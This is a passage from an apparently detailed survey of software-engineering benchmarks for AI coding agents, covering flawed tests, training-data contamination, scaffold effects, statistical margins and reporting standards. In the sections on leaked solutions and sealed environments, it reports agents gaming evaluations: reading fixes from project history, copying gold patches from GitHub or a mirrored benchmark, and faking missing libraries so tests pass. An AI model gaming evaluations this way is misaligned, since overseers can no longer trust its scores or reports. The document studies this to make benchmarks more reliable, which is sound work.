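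More determined attempts to break patches reject more of them. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that first adds tests for code that a patch affects but the old tests never reach. A model then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and the method adds further tests to reject those. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, and the score of the agent that had led the Verified leaderboard fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues classed 26% of a small model's passing patches as wrong, using a script for each to show that it broke behaviour shared by the old code and the gold patch. These percentages come from different models and tasks, so they do not show a trend, but even the lowest estimate, 11%, is larger than the gap between many neighbouring leaderboard entries.

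Datacurve audited Pro for both errors and reported rates of 8.5% for wrong solutions that passed and 24% for correct solutions that failed. Datacurve makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, and used a language model to decide which solutions were correct, so the figures need more support. Their effect on a score also depends on what they are percentages of. A model that truly solves 40% of the tasks would score 35.5% if the grader failed 24% of its correct solutions and passed 8.5% of its wrong ones. It would score 24.5% if the grader wrongly failed 24% of all its attempts and wrongly passed 8.5% of all its attempts.

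### The ceiling argument

If some tasks reject correct patches, a model that solves every sound task should still score below 100%, and OpenAI's counts can be used to calculate how far below. Tasks whose only fault is a weak test don't lower the model's score, because a correct patch still passes them. The agent-assisted review put 4.1% of Pro's tasks in this group, and the engineers put 9.4% there.

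| | Verified | Pro, agent-assisted review | Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Judged broken | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Broken only because tests are too weak | none counted | 30 | 69 |
| Should reject correct patches | 82 | 170 | 180 |
| Highest score without passing any of those | 83.6% | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Best score when OpenAI published | 80.9% | 80.3% | 80.3% |

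On Verified, the best score was just under the ceiling, which fits OpenAI's observation that progress had slowed to six points in six months. But the ceiling is not firm, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. If all 31 are among the 82, that model could score at most 449 out of 500, or 89.8%.

The best model on Pro scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks, but the agent-assisted review left only 561 tasks that a correct patch could be expected to pass. The model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks that even a correct patch would be expected to fail, or at least 36 by the engineers' count.

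A model may already know the answers. OpenAI found that models could recite some of Verified's gold patches, though it saw much less of this in Pro. An agent with internet access can also look up the fix. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired edition of the benchmark, that one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of those when they blocked the site.

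Good guesses probably account for some of the rest. The name of a new function may follow the naming conventions of the surrounding code, and programmers and models often make the same arbitrary choice. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks that human reviewers had called fine. The tests for these tasks did require unstated details, such as an exact error message or a fixed order for a list, but nearly all the top submissions had chosen the same ones. Across all flagged tasks in Verified, the 30 best submissions still averaged 31%, compared with 88% on the others. A flag therefore means only that a correct patch can fail, although the ceiling calculation assumes that every patch will.

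Some labels may also have been too harsh. Dan and colleagues' own language-model audits of Pro flagged 200 tasks, but engineers who checked the claims rejected them for 45. Other faults were clearly real. Of the 27 tasks whose instructions Dan and colleagues repaired, 18 had been failed by every system that attempted the old version, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to supply the unstated details, first from the issue alone and then with the repository available, and comparing models released at different times. A model that can produce the name `get_annotation` without being shown any of pylint's code probably saw it in training.

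### Remedies and their costs

The obvious fix for narrow tests is to check only behaviour that the description states or implies, as Datacurve aimed to do when it wrote new tests for DeepSWE. Loosening old tests is quicker than writing new ones, and in Aggarwal and Hu's experiment it typically meant changing 11 lines per task, but it is easy to loosen them too much. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the loosening of tests that were already fair, most of the patches that then passed came from five tasks. In four of these, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Another loosened test, for a task where the output should contain a path to pylint, would have accepted `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

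Instead of changing the test, a builder can add the missing requirement to the description. One Pro task asks for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents followed the instructions and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. After Dan and colleagues added a sentence about dropping the `.app` ending, all five systems they tried solved the task, which none had solved before. Zhang and colleagues made similar repairs to SWE-Gym. A small model's successes in eight attempts rose by an average of 2.1 on the repaired tasks and did not change on the tasks they had left alone.

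This approach fails when a test depends on incidental details of the gold patch, because stating the requirement would reveal the solution. Dan and colleagues discarded such tasks. In SWE-Gym, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed both a check for leaked solutions and a second audit.

The cheapest way to reduce false positives is to run all of a project's tests, as Wang and colleagues did. This takes more computing time, and someone has to exclude tests that only check style, such as one that forbids spaces at the end of a line. Generated tests can find more false positives. In the UTBoost study, they cost an average of $1.60 per task in model fees and took 300 hours of server time to run, and two people reviewed every disagreement between an agent's patch and the gold patch.

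That review matters because generated tests usually take their expected answers from the gold patch, which turns its arbitrary choices into requirements. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that the SWE-ABS developers inspected all 500 tasks before their main experiment and found 53 with new tests of this kind, which they revised or removed. New tests may also miss most of the wrong patches. Zhang and colleagues turned their scripts into 493 extra tests, which caught only about a quarter of the false positives.

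Several reference solutions per task would help with both errors. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes a benchmark for test writing that gives each issue a pool of correct patches and a pool of incorrect ones. A builder could use such pools to check a grader, which should pass every correct patch and fail every incorrect one. But somebody must first establish which patches are correct, and Wang and colleagues could not decide this for two-thirds of the patches they inspected. If the correct patches all come from similar models, they may also contain the same guesses, and a test that is too narrow could then go undetected. Dan and colleagues got a more independent solution for each description they repaired after a flag. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch solved the task from the new description alone, and they kept the repair only if that solution passed the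 hidden tests.

Human review takes many hours and still misses faults. Three developers had approved each of the tasks in Verified where OpenAI or Yu and colleagues later found problems. To repair Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, about two hours per task. Language models had flagged 161 of these by comparing each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch. Dan and colleagues found the other 39 by running strong agents on the benchmark and examining their failures. Some faults showed up only when the tests rejected an agent's reasonable solution.

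## When the model already has the answer

Programmers fixed most of the bugs in these benchmarks long ago, and the fixes are public. A model's training data may therefore include the fix, or the model may be able to find it during the test, in the test environment's files or on the web. Blocking network access stops a model from looking up a fix online, but it can still use one it learned in training.

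### Asking a model what it remembers

OpenAI first saw signs of exposure in its own models. The tests for `django__django-14725` require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the task mentioned that Django might have added such a setting around version 4.1. A model trained on Django's release notes can therefore pass a test that another model might fail with a reasonable fix.

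To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw details out of each model. It could adapt its questions to earlier answers and write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to see whether GPT-5's questions had given the answer away. OpenAI's staff then read the examples they published.

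All three models reproduced some task details from memory. Given only the ID of the username task, `django__django-11099`, Gemini 3 Flash produced the gist of the issue, the old and new patterns, and the line numbers of the edits.

The example for GPT-5.2 was `django__django-11451`, an issue about a needless database query when someone logs in without a username. Given part of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 named the file and the function and gave the two lines that the gold patch adds. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines at the top of the function, before the code that looks for the username under another label, such as an email address. In that position, they would stop some valid users from logging in.

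For `astropy__astropy-13236`, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word, along with the code beneath it. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they appear in older copies of Astropy as well as in the patch. Quoting them shows that the model had seen Astropy's code, but not necessarily the fix.

On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. This was one reason OpenAI briefly recommended Pro.

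A probe of this kind can show that a model has seen a task, but it can't measure how much that exposure raised the model's score. The title of the login issue already states what the function should do, so GPT-5.2 might well have fixed it without remembering anything. A failure to recall a task also doesn't prove that the model never saw it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) deliberately exposed a small model to six sets of maths and science questions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Three detection methods averaged between 47 and 57 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

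### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Another test gives a model too little information to succeed by reasoning alone. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, but no code, and asked which file needed to change. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right on 76% of the tasks in Verified. On 245 tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas, no model exceeded 53%. Some issues name the file or quote an import statement that reveals it, but o3 still scored 70% on Verified with those issues excluded.

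They also showed eight models the code just before each edit and asked them to continue it. o3-mini reproduced at least one edited block exactly in 11.7% of the tasks, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 31.6%. But a block can be a single line, and some lines are easy to predict from the code above them.

The main confounder in the file test is ordinary knowledge of a project. Anyone who has worked on Django would look for a username validator in a file called `validators.py`. Liang and colleagues tried to separate this knowledge from memory of particular tasks by adding 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects as SWE-bench. Accuracy fell on these issues, which is consistent with memorisation, but they may also contain fewer clues to the right file.

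*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) uses a stricter test, in which the model sees only the issue text and must name every file that the gold patch edits. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 63% to 65% of Verified tasks, but on only 12% of tasks from BeetleBox, another collection of bugs, and 8% to 19% of tasks from SWE-rebench.

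Requiring the model to find every correct file exaggerates the gap if fixes in the other collections touch more files. When one correct file was enough, the gap between Claude 3.5's scores on Verified and BeetleBox shrank from 65% against 12% to 73% against 43%. When it was also given a list of the project's files, Claude 3.5 found at least one correct file on 87% of SWE-rebench's January 2025 tasks and 84% of Verified's, but it still found every correct file more often on Verified (76% against 43%). A model that remembers how Django arranges its files already has such a list, so part of its advantage on Verified comes from familiarity with the benchmark's 12 projects rather than with its 500 fixes.

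### What exposure is worth in points

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect on scores by removing the tasks that a model had probably seen. To test whether a model trained on a project, the method shows it the beginnings of distinctive snippets from the project and counts how often it supplies a rare word that comes next. The method then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. On three models whose training data is public, the method was usually right about which tasks they had seen. Over 85% of the projects behind six bug-fixing benchmarks, including Verified, appear in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models.

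The leading entry on Verified in October 2025 solved 394 of the 500 tasks (78.8%), but 130 of the 174 that its model had probably not seen (74.7%). The top ten entries' scores were 5% to 12% lower, in relative terms, on probably unseen tasks than on the full set. The drop was more than 20% for tasks that would take a developer one to four hours, but this figure is based on very few tasks. The leader solved 9 of the 25 unseen tasks of this length, and would have solved 11 at its rate on all tasks of this length.

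The unseen tasks are also harder on average. Tasks of over an hour make up 15% of them but only 9% of Verified. If the unseen tasks had the same mix of estimated difficulty as the full set, the leader would score 77.6%, which reduces its loss from 4.1 points to 1.2, and the tenth entry's loss would fall from 8.3 points to 5.3. The method could also understate the loss, because it looks for the fix only in the project's code, and a model can also learn about a fix from release notes, as GPT-5.2 apparently did.

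Wu and colleagues found that the relative loss shrank from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for one from 2025. They took this as a sign that newer models depend less on memory, and concluded that the benchmark still reflects real progress.

Another approach keeps all the tasks but disguises the code. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models remembered the tasks in Verified. People revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without any code, and checked its responses for details it had not yet been given. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

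They then reworded the issues, renamed the projects' files, classes and functions, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote some code without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Their software translated the agent's edits back into the original names for grading. Three of the four models lost between 6.0 and 11.2 points. The fourth, which they ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, lost 14.4 points.

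Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most two points. The agents spent more than 80% of their extra actions navigating the code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

Strange names could make code harder to follow even for a model that had never seen it. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at 17.27%. This suggests that strange names alone don't lower the score, but it isn't conclusive because the model solved only 19 tasks. A loss in proportion to the one on Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

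### Old and new tasks, public and private code

The simplest test for contamination compares a model's score on tasks from before its training cutoff with its score on later tasks, whose fixes it can't have memorised. The two groups of tasks also differ in more than their dates. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.27% on the newer tasks, a gap of nearly 30 points, but disguising the Verified tasks lowered its score by only 11.2 points. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because the newer tasks are harder.

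The newer tasks can also be easier. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) tested models on bugs in LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, which turn source code into programs a machine can run. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on bugs fixed after the models' release than on the full set of recent bugs. The later bugs included fewer medium and hard cases, which may explain the result. The result does not rule out that memory helped the models on the older bugs.

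One way to detect contamination is to predict each task's difficulty in advance and look for tasks that turn out easier for models than predicted. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) tried this on the Django login task that GPT-5.2 had recalled. The task was 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted, which is consistent with contamination. But one task is weak evidence, since the prediction itself may be off by that much.

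Comparing public with private code has a similar weakness. When Scale released SWE-bench Pro in 2025, the best score was 23.3% on the public tasks and 17.8% on the tasks from start-ups' private code. Models are much less likely to have trained on the private code, but it also comes from different companies, which document and design their code differently. With only 276 private tasks, the 5.5-point gap also has a margin of error of about five points either way.

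### Solutions left within reach

Some SWE-bench Pro environments included changes made after the task's starting point, so the fix was among the files on the agent's machine. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve had found Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 reading the solution there in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed.

ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) gives the figures as shares of passing runs, about 18% for Opus 4.7 and 25% for Opus 4.6. The two sets of figures are compatible if between half and two-thirds of the reviewed runs passed. AI Engineer's summary of a conference talk on the findings adds about 1% for Gemini models and no cases for GPT models. However, it describes all of these as attempts to use the history, and notes that the talk did not give exact denominators.

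Agents with internet access can also find the fix online. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes an audit at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. A model read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on Pro, without being told which had passed. It judged that the agent had found the fix on the web in 57% of the runs and in the project's history in 9%. The agent had retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful runs.

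When Cursor removed the history and restricted the network, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Retrieved answers had accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points, but it lost only 14, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without help. Similarly, when Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, the model that had copied fixes from the site still solved about two-thirds of the tasks it had copied fixes for.

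The size of the loss also varies between models, which can change their order. Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, each at the model's highest listed setting, show this:

| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
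| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6 is last of the six in the open environment and third in the sealed one. Jain warns that the gaps depend on the instructions, and that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when told to work without stopping.

### Sealing the environment

Giving the agent a copy of the project without its later history fixes the first leak. The SWE-bench project has done this for its own environments, but anyone who downloaded them earlier may still have the old ones, as Cursor did. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, found the same leak in Pro. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it describes hiding the history until grading and blocking GitHub's addresses, and warns that stronger models may find ways around these fixes.

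A list of blocked sites leaves every other site open. One agent in Cursor's audit found a copy of SWE-bench on another website, with hidden tests and gold patches. It is safer to block everything and allow only what the run needs. Cursor allowed sites that distribute software libraries, while Dan and colleagues allowed only the connection to the model itself. Before they closed the network, 32 of 642 runs by Claude Opus 5 contacted sites that host code, and 25 downloaded the task's own project.

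With the network closed, some agents that could not download a library made a fake version of it outside their patch, so the tests passed on the agent's machine. Dan and colleagues therefore apply each patch to a fresh copy of the environment and grade it there, which removes anything the agent changed elsewhere. They check separately for fakes inside the patch.

Programmers normally read documentation and search the web, so a sealed environment is less like their real work. Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow both, provided that whoever reports the score says so.

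### Keeping the answers out of training data

A canary string is a unique line of text that a benchmark's makers put in its files so that AI companies can find them and leave them out of training data. It works only if the companies filter for it. It also leaves a large gap for tasks taken from GitHub, because the original issue and pull request don't contain the string. OpenAI recommends strict filtering and suggests putting published datasets behind a password, but a password doesn't cover the original GitHub pages either.

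Renewed tasks avoid the problem for as long as they are newer than the model. A task that is new to one model may be in the next model's training data, so benchmarks need a continuing supply of new tasks. Automated pipelines such as *SWE-rebench* (2025) can provide them, but *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cautions that these pipelines struggle to guarantee quality and that repeated human checking is too expensive. The survey recommends fixed benchmarks for comparing methods and renewed ones for judging the latest models. Renewal doesn't prevent a model from looking up the fix, which is already public when the task enters the benchmark.

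OpenAI found weaker signs of recall on Pro, which is consistent with Scale's reasons for choosing copyleft code, but the licence did not stop agents from finding the fixes online. Private code protects against both recall and online lookup while it stays private. Testing a model that runs on its maker's servers requires sending the code to that company, so the benchmark's owner needs an agreement that the company will not train on it.

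Newly written tasks, such as those in DeepSWE, have no earlier fix that a model could have trained on or could look up. Epoch AI notes that agents also work on them without internet access. Publishing the solutions weakens this protection because later models can train on them.

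## Running a benchmark and reporting the score

Epoch AI publishes details of how it runs SWE-bench Verified. Before a run, the tester picks the exact version of the model and, for most recent models, a reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model writes out before it acts. For each task, Epoch AI starts a container that holds the old version of the project, without the later history or any network access. The prompt contains the issue, a list of tools and a limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes and that AI companies charge for. It also tells the model not to change the tests. The grader uses its own copies of the tests, so a model that renamed a function and updated the tests to match would fail.

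The model then takes one action at a time, and after each one it sees the result and a reminder of how many tokens it has left. Long runs get expensive quickly because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads about 10 million tokens in a run of 100 turns and about 40 million in a run of 200. Epoch AI allows 2 million new tokens and 20 million reread tokens per task, and in practice only models stuck in a loop reach these limits.

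The grader marks the patch when the model submits its work or hits a limit. The tester also needs a rule for runs that break off. On DeepSWE, according to Epoch AI, an attempt that runs out of time or exceeds the context window counts as a failure, while one interrupted by a fault at the model's provider isn't counted. These rules can matter a good deal for slow models. Vals AI, a company that tests models, recorded an average of 64 minutes per task for GLM 5.3 Flash and three minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A one-hour limit would probably have caused GLM 5.3 Flash to fail many tasks it could solve.

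Testers other than Epoch AI also leave out tasks that don't run properly on their machines. OpenAI used 477 of Verified's 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This usually changes the score very little. For example, GPT-5 mini scored 59.9% on all 500 tasks and would have scored 59.8% on the 484 that Epoch AI uses.

### More than one attempt

Models choose their words partly at random, so a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a tester makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the standard estimate, which Chen and colleagues used for HumanEval, is

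pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task and only one succeeds. Of the C(4, 2) = 6 possible pairs of attempts, C(3, 2) = 3 contain no success, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. Pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 100%. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c of the n attempts succeed, gives 44% for pass@2 and is too low on average.

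The DeepSWE leaderboard reports both pass@1 and pass@4 from four runs of every task. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others scores 50% on both measures, while a model that solves every task half the time scores 50% on pass@1 and 94% on pass@4. The second model would be very useful to someone who could recognise a correct patch. The benchmark uses hidden tests to identify correct patches, but a programmer with a new bug seldom has such tests. Pass@1 is therefore closer to what a programmer gets from asking once, and comparing one model's pass@4 with another's pass@1 is unfair.

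### How much the set-up matters

CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, ran several models on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro with Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line. It also ran OpenAI's models with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and compared the results with the developers' figures:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
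| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

GPT-5.4 beats Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' own figures but loses by 6.2 points on the common scaffold. The choice of scaffold also changes how much a larger model seems to help. GPT-5.4 leads its nano version by 13 points with Terminus-2 but by less than 3 with Codex. Even with Codex, CAIS's score for GPT-5.4 was 3 points lower than the one OpenAI had reported. Part of that difference might be because CAIS hid the projects' later history and blocked GitHub, and the rest might be chance.

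A model doesn't always score higher with its developer's own scaffold. When Vals AI tested GPT-5.5 on Verified, the model scored 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent (the SWE-bench project's command-line scaffold), 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% with Factory's agent. Claude Opus 4.8 also did better with mini-SWE-agent (88.6%) than with Anthropic's Claude Code (85.8%). Codex and Claude Code took about a quarter as long as mini-SWE-agent and cost half as much or less, so they may have scored lower because they stopped sooner. That can't be the whole explanation, because Factory's agent also scored lower, even though its run took nearly as long as mini-SWE-agent's and cost almost as much.

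Using the same scaffold removes some of these differences but not all. In February 2026 the SWE-bench team ran mini-SWE-agent on Verified with the same prompt for every model, and Willison lists the ten best results. Vals AI tested the same ten models with the same scaffold, and its scores differ from the team's by 0.4 to 3.4 points, or about 2 on average. The team scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.8% and Opus 4.6 at 75.6%, while Vals AI scored them at 76.4% and 78.2%, which reverses their order. The two testers may have used different reasoning settings, and a model's score also varies by chance from run to run. Whatever the cause, a gap of a point or two on a leaderboard is weak evidence that one model is better.

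Both testers scored Opus 4.5 about 4 points below the 80.9% that Anthropic reported, but Vals AI's scores for Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 match Anthropic's to the decimal.

A model's score depends on the limits set for the run as well as the tools. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale's first results on Pro. It scores 36.3% on the leaderboard at *SWE-Bench Pro*, with up to 250 turns, no cap on cost and high reasoning effort. Epoch AI reports that scores also rose "significantly" when it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, but it gives no figure. Because it made these changes together, it's unclear which one raised scores the most. Its default chart now shows only results from the new set-up.

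Tables in launch announcements often compare scores from different set-ups. Digital Applied (2026) points out that Anthropic ran Fable 5 five times and averaged the scores, but copied its competitors' figures from their own publications. A score listed under one model's name can also include another model's work. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line, Fable 5's safety filters handed 20.9% of the attempts over to Opus 4.8 partway through.

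### The margin of error

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the bugs its builder might have chosen, and a different sample would have given a different score. For a resolve rate p on N tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

The 95% margin of error for a score of 80% on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks is 2.9 points either way. For a score of 70% on DeepSWE's 113 tasks, it is 8.4 points. Scale calculates the margins on its leaderboard in a similar way. The formula treats tasks as independent, which makes the margin too narrow when many tasks come from the same project. Django supplies 231 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, so a model that knows Django well gains on many of them together. The true margin is therefore wider when the score is used to estimate how a model would do on other Python projects.

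Running the same tasks again removes only part of the error. Suppose a model solves 60% of the DeepSWE tasks every time, another 20% half the time, and the rest never, so its average score is 70%. The margin of error is 8.4 points after one run, 7.7 after four, and 7.4 after a thousand. More runs average out the luck of individual attempts, but they don't reduce the error that comes from using only 113 tasks.

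An interval calculated only from the differences between runs, like the one on the DeepSWE leaderboard, would be about 2 points either way after four runs of this model. That interval is right for predicting the score if someone ran these tasks again, but far too narrow for a claim about programming tasks in general. It is also a mistake to treat four runs of 113 tasks as 452 separate tasks. This gives a margin of 4.2 points, which is too wide for the first purpose and too narrow for the second.

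Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise than the separate margins suggest. If the sample contains many hard tasks, both scores drop, and the difference between them changes much less. Suppose two models attempt Pro's 731 tasks with these results:

| | Model B solves it | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model A solves it | 543 | 42 |
| Model A fails | 20 | 126 |

Model A scores 80.0% and Model B 77.0%. If a reader has only those two percentages, the margin on the 3-point difference is 4.2 points, so the models might be equal. A paired comparison looks at the 62 tasks on which the models disagree. With b tasks that only A solves and c that only B solves, the margin is

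1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

which comes to 2.1 points. The difference is now larger than its margin, and Model A is probably better at this kind of task. The calculation needs the result for every task, which is a good reason to publish them.

### Scores from 2023 to late 2026

| Date | Benchmark | Leading score | Model | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | about 2% | Claude 2 | The benchmark's developers |
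| August 2025 | Verified | 74.9% | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Verified | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Verified | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Verified | 97.0% | Claude Opus 5 | Vals AI |
| September 2025 | Pro | 23.3% | GPT-5 | Scale |
| June 2026 | Pro | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Pro | 93.0% | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |

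When Opus 4.5 came out, ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* listed its closest rivals at 77.9% and 76.2%. The best score on Verified was still 80.9% in February 2026, but scores then jumped. R&D World (2026) collected the June figures for Mythos 5. Vals AI stopped testing new models on Verified after September because scores were close to the maximum.

OpenAI noted that the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that 57-point rise comes from changes in the test settings. GPT-5 gained 13 points on Scale's leaderboard with the later settings, so better models may account for closer to 44 points.

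The aggregator LLM Reference took the newest Pro scores from the system cards, or technical reports, that Anthropic publishes with its models. It lists 93.0% for Fable 5.2 and 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose card is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 22 September. Both scores are averages of five runs at maximum effort. LLM Reference notes that neither card names the scaffold, and that the Opus 5.5 card does not specify whether the tasks were Pro's public ones.

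These scores are well above the ceilings that OpenAI's audits imply. To reach 97.0% on Verified, a model has to pass at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI judged broken. If Fable 5.2's score is for Pro's public tasks, the model passed at least 119 of the 170 that the agent-assisted review flagged as broken. Unless OpenAI mislabelled many of these tasks, the last few points are weak evidence of which model repairs code better.

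The ranking can also reverse on another benchmark. CodingFleet's *The Two Titans of May 2026* (June 2026) listed Opus 4.8 at 69.2% on Pro and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%, both from their developers' own figures. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 led by 70% to 58%. DeepSWE uses the same scaffold for every model, while the developers' Pro figures come from different scaffolds. But without the results for each task, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's 12-point lead is also about 12 points.

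Developers have since moved on to newer tests. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* contains no version of SWE-bench and lists two other coding benchmarks:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% |

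These benchmarks leave much more room for improvement than Verified or Pro. Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode but loses to it on FrontierSWE. Most scores are for each model's highest effort setting, but Gemini 4 Carbon's FrontierCode score is for medium effort, so it may understate what that model can do.

### What a report must state

Of the 25 highest Pro scores on LLM Reference, only seven come with the name of a scaffold. Some are not even for the same test. The developers of the Qwen models corrected faulty tasks before running them, and the developers of one Ornith model marked solutions as wrong if the model had cheated. Anyone who wants to repeat a run, or compare it with another, needs at least the following:

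| What to state | Example from a published run |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and reasoning effort | `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, high effort (Scale) |
| Benchmark version and omitted or altered tasks | 484 of 500 tasks, one with an amended list of tests (Epoch AI) |
| Scaffold and its version, prompt and tools | Terminus-2, command line only (CAIS) |
| Limits on tokens, turns, time and money | 250 turns, no cap on cost (Scale) |
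| Network access and project history | GitHub blocked, history hidden until grading (CAIS) |
| Computing resources | 8 processors and 16 GB of memory per task (CAIS) |
| Number of attempts and how they combine | Four runs of every task, averaged as pass@1 (Epoch AI, on DeepSWE) |
| Which errors count as failures | Timeouts count, provider faults don't (Epoch AI, on DeepSWE) |
| Cost, tokens and time per task | $1.29, 1.09 million tokens and 9 minutes 37 seconds (Vals AI, Claude Opus 5) |

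A report should include cost alongside the score because models with nearly equal scores can differ widely in price. On Verified, Claude Opus 5 solved three more of the 500 tasks than DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, but it cost $1.29 per task compared with $0.10. Cost per solved task is also useful because it includes the money spent on failed attempts. By CodingFleet's figures, GPT-5.5 cost $6.61 per DeepSWE task and Opus 4.8 cost $12.58, or about $9 and $22 per solved task. If the per-task figures cover single attempts, the full four runs cost roughly $3,000 for GPT-5.5 and $5,700 for Opus 4.8.

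A cost in dollars also goes out of date when prices change. Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1, so a run that used the same number of tokens would cost 20% less. If a report gives separate counts of input, cached input and output tokens, readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

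## Tests for existing code, judged by coverage and mutation

In bug fixing, hidden tests check the model's code. When the model writes the tests, the grader needs a way to judge them. The usual benchmark gives the model a function or a file and treats that code as correct. The tests have to compile, run and pass on that code. A test that checks nothing also passes, so the grader also measures coverage and mutation score.

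### What the two measures count

Line coverage is the simplest measure:

line coverage = lines the tests execute / all executable lines × 100%

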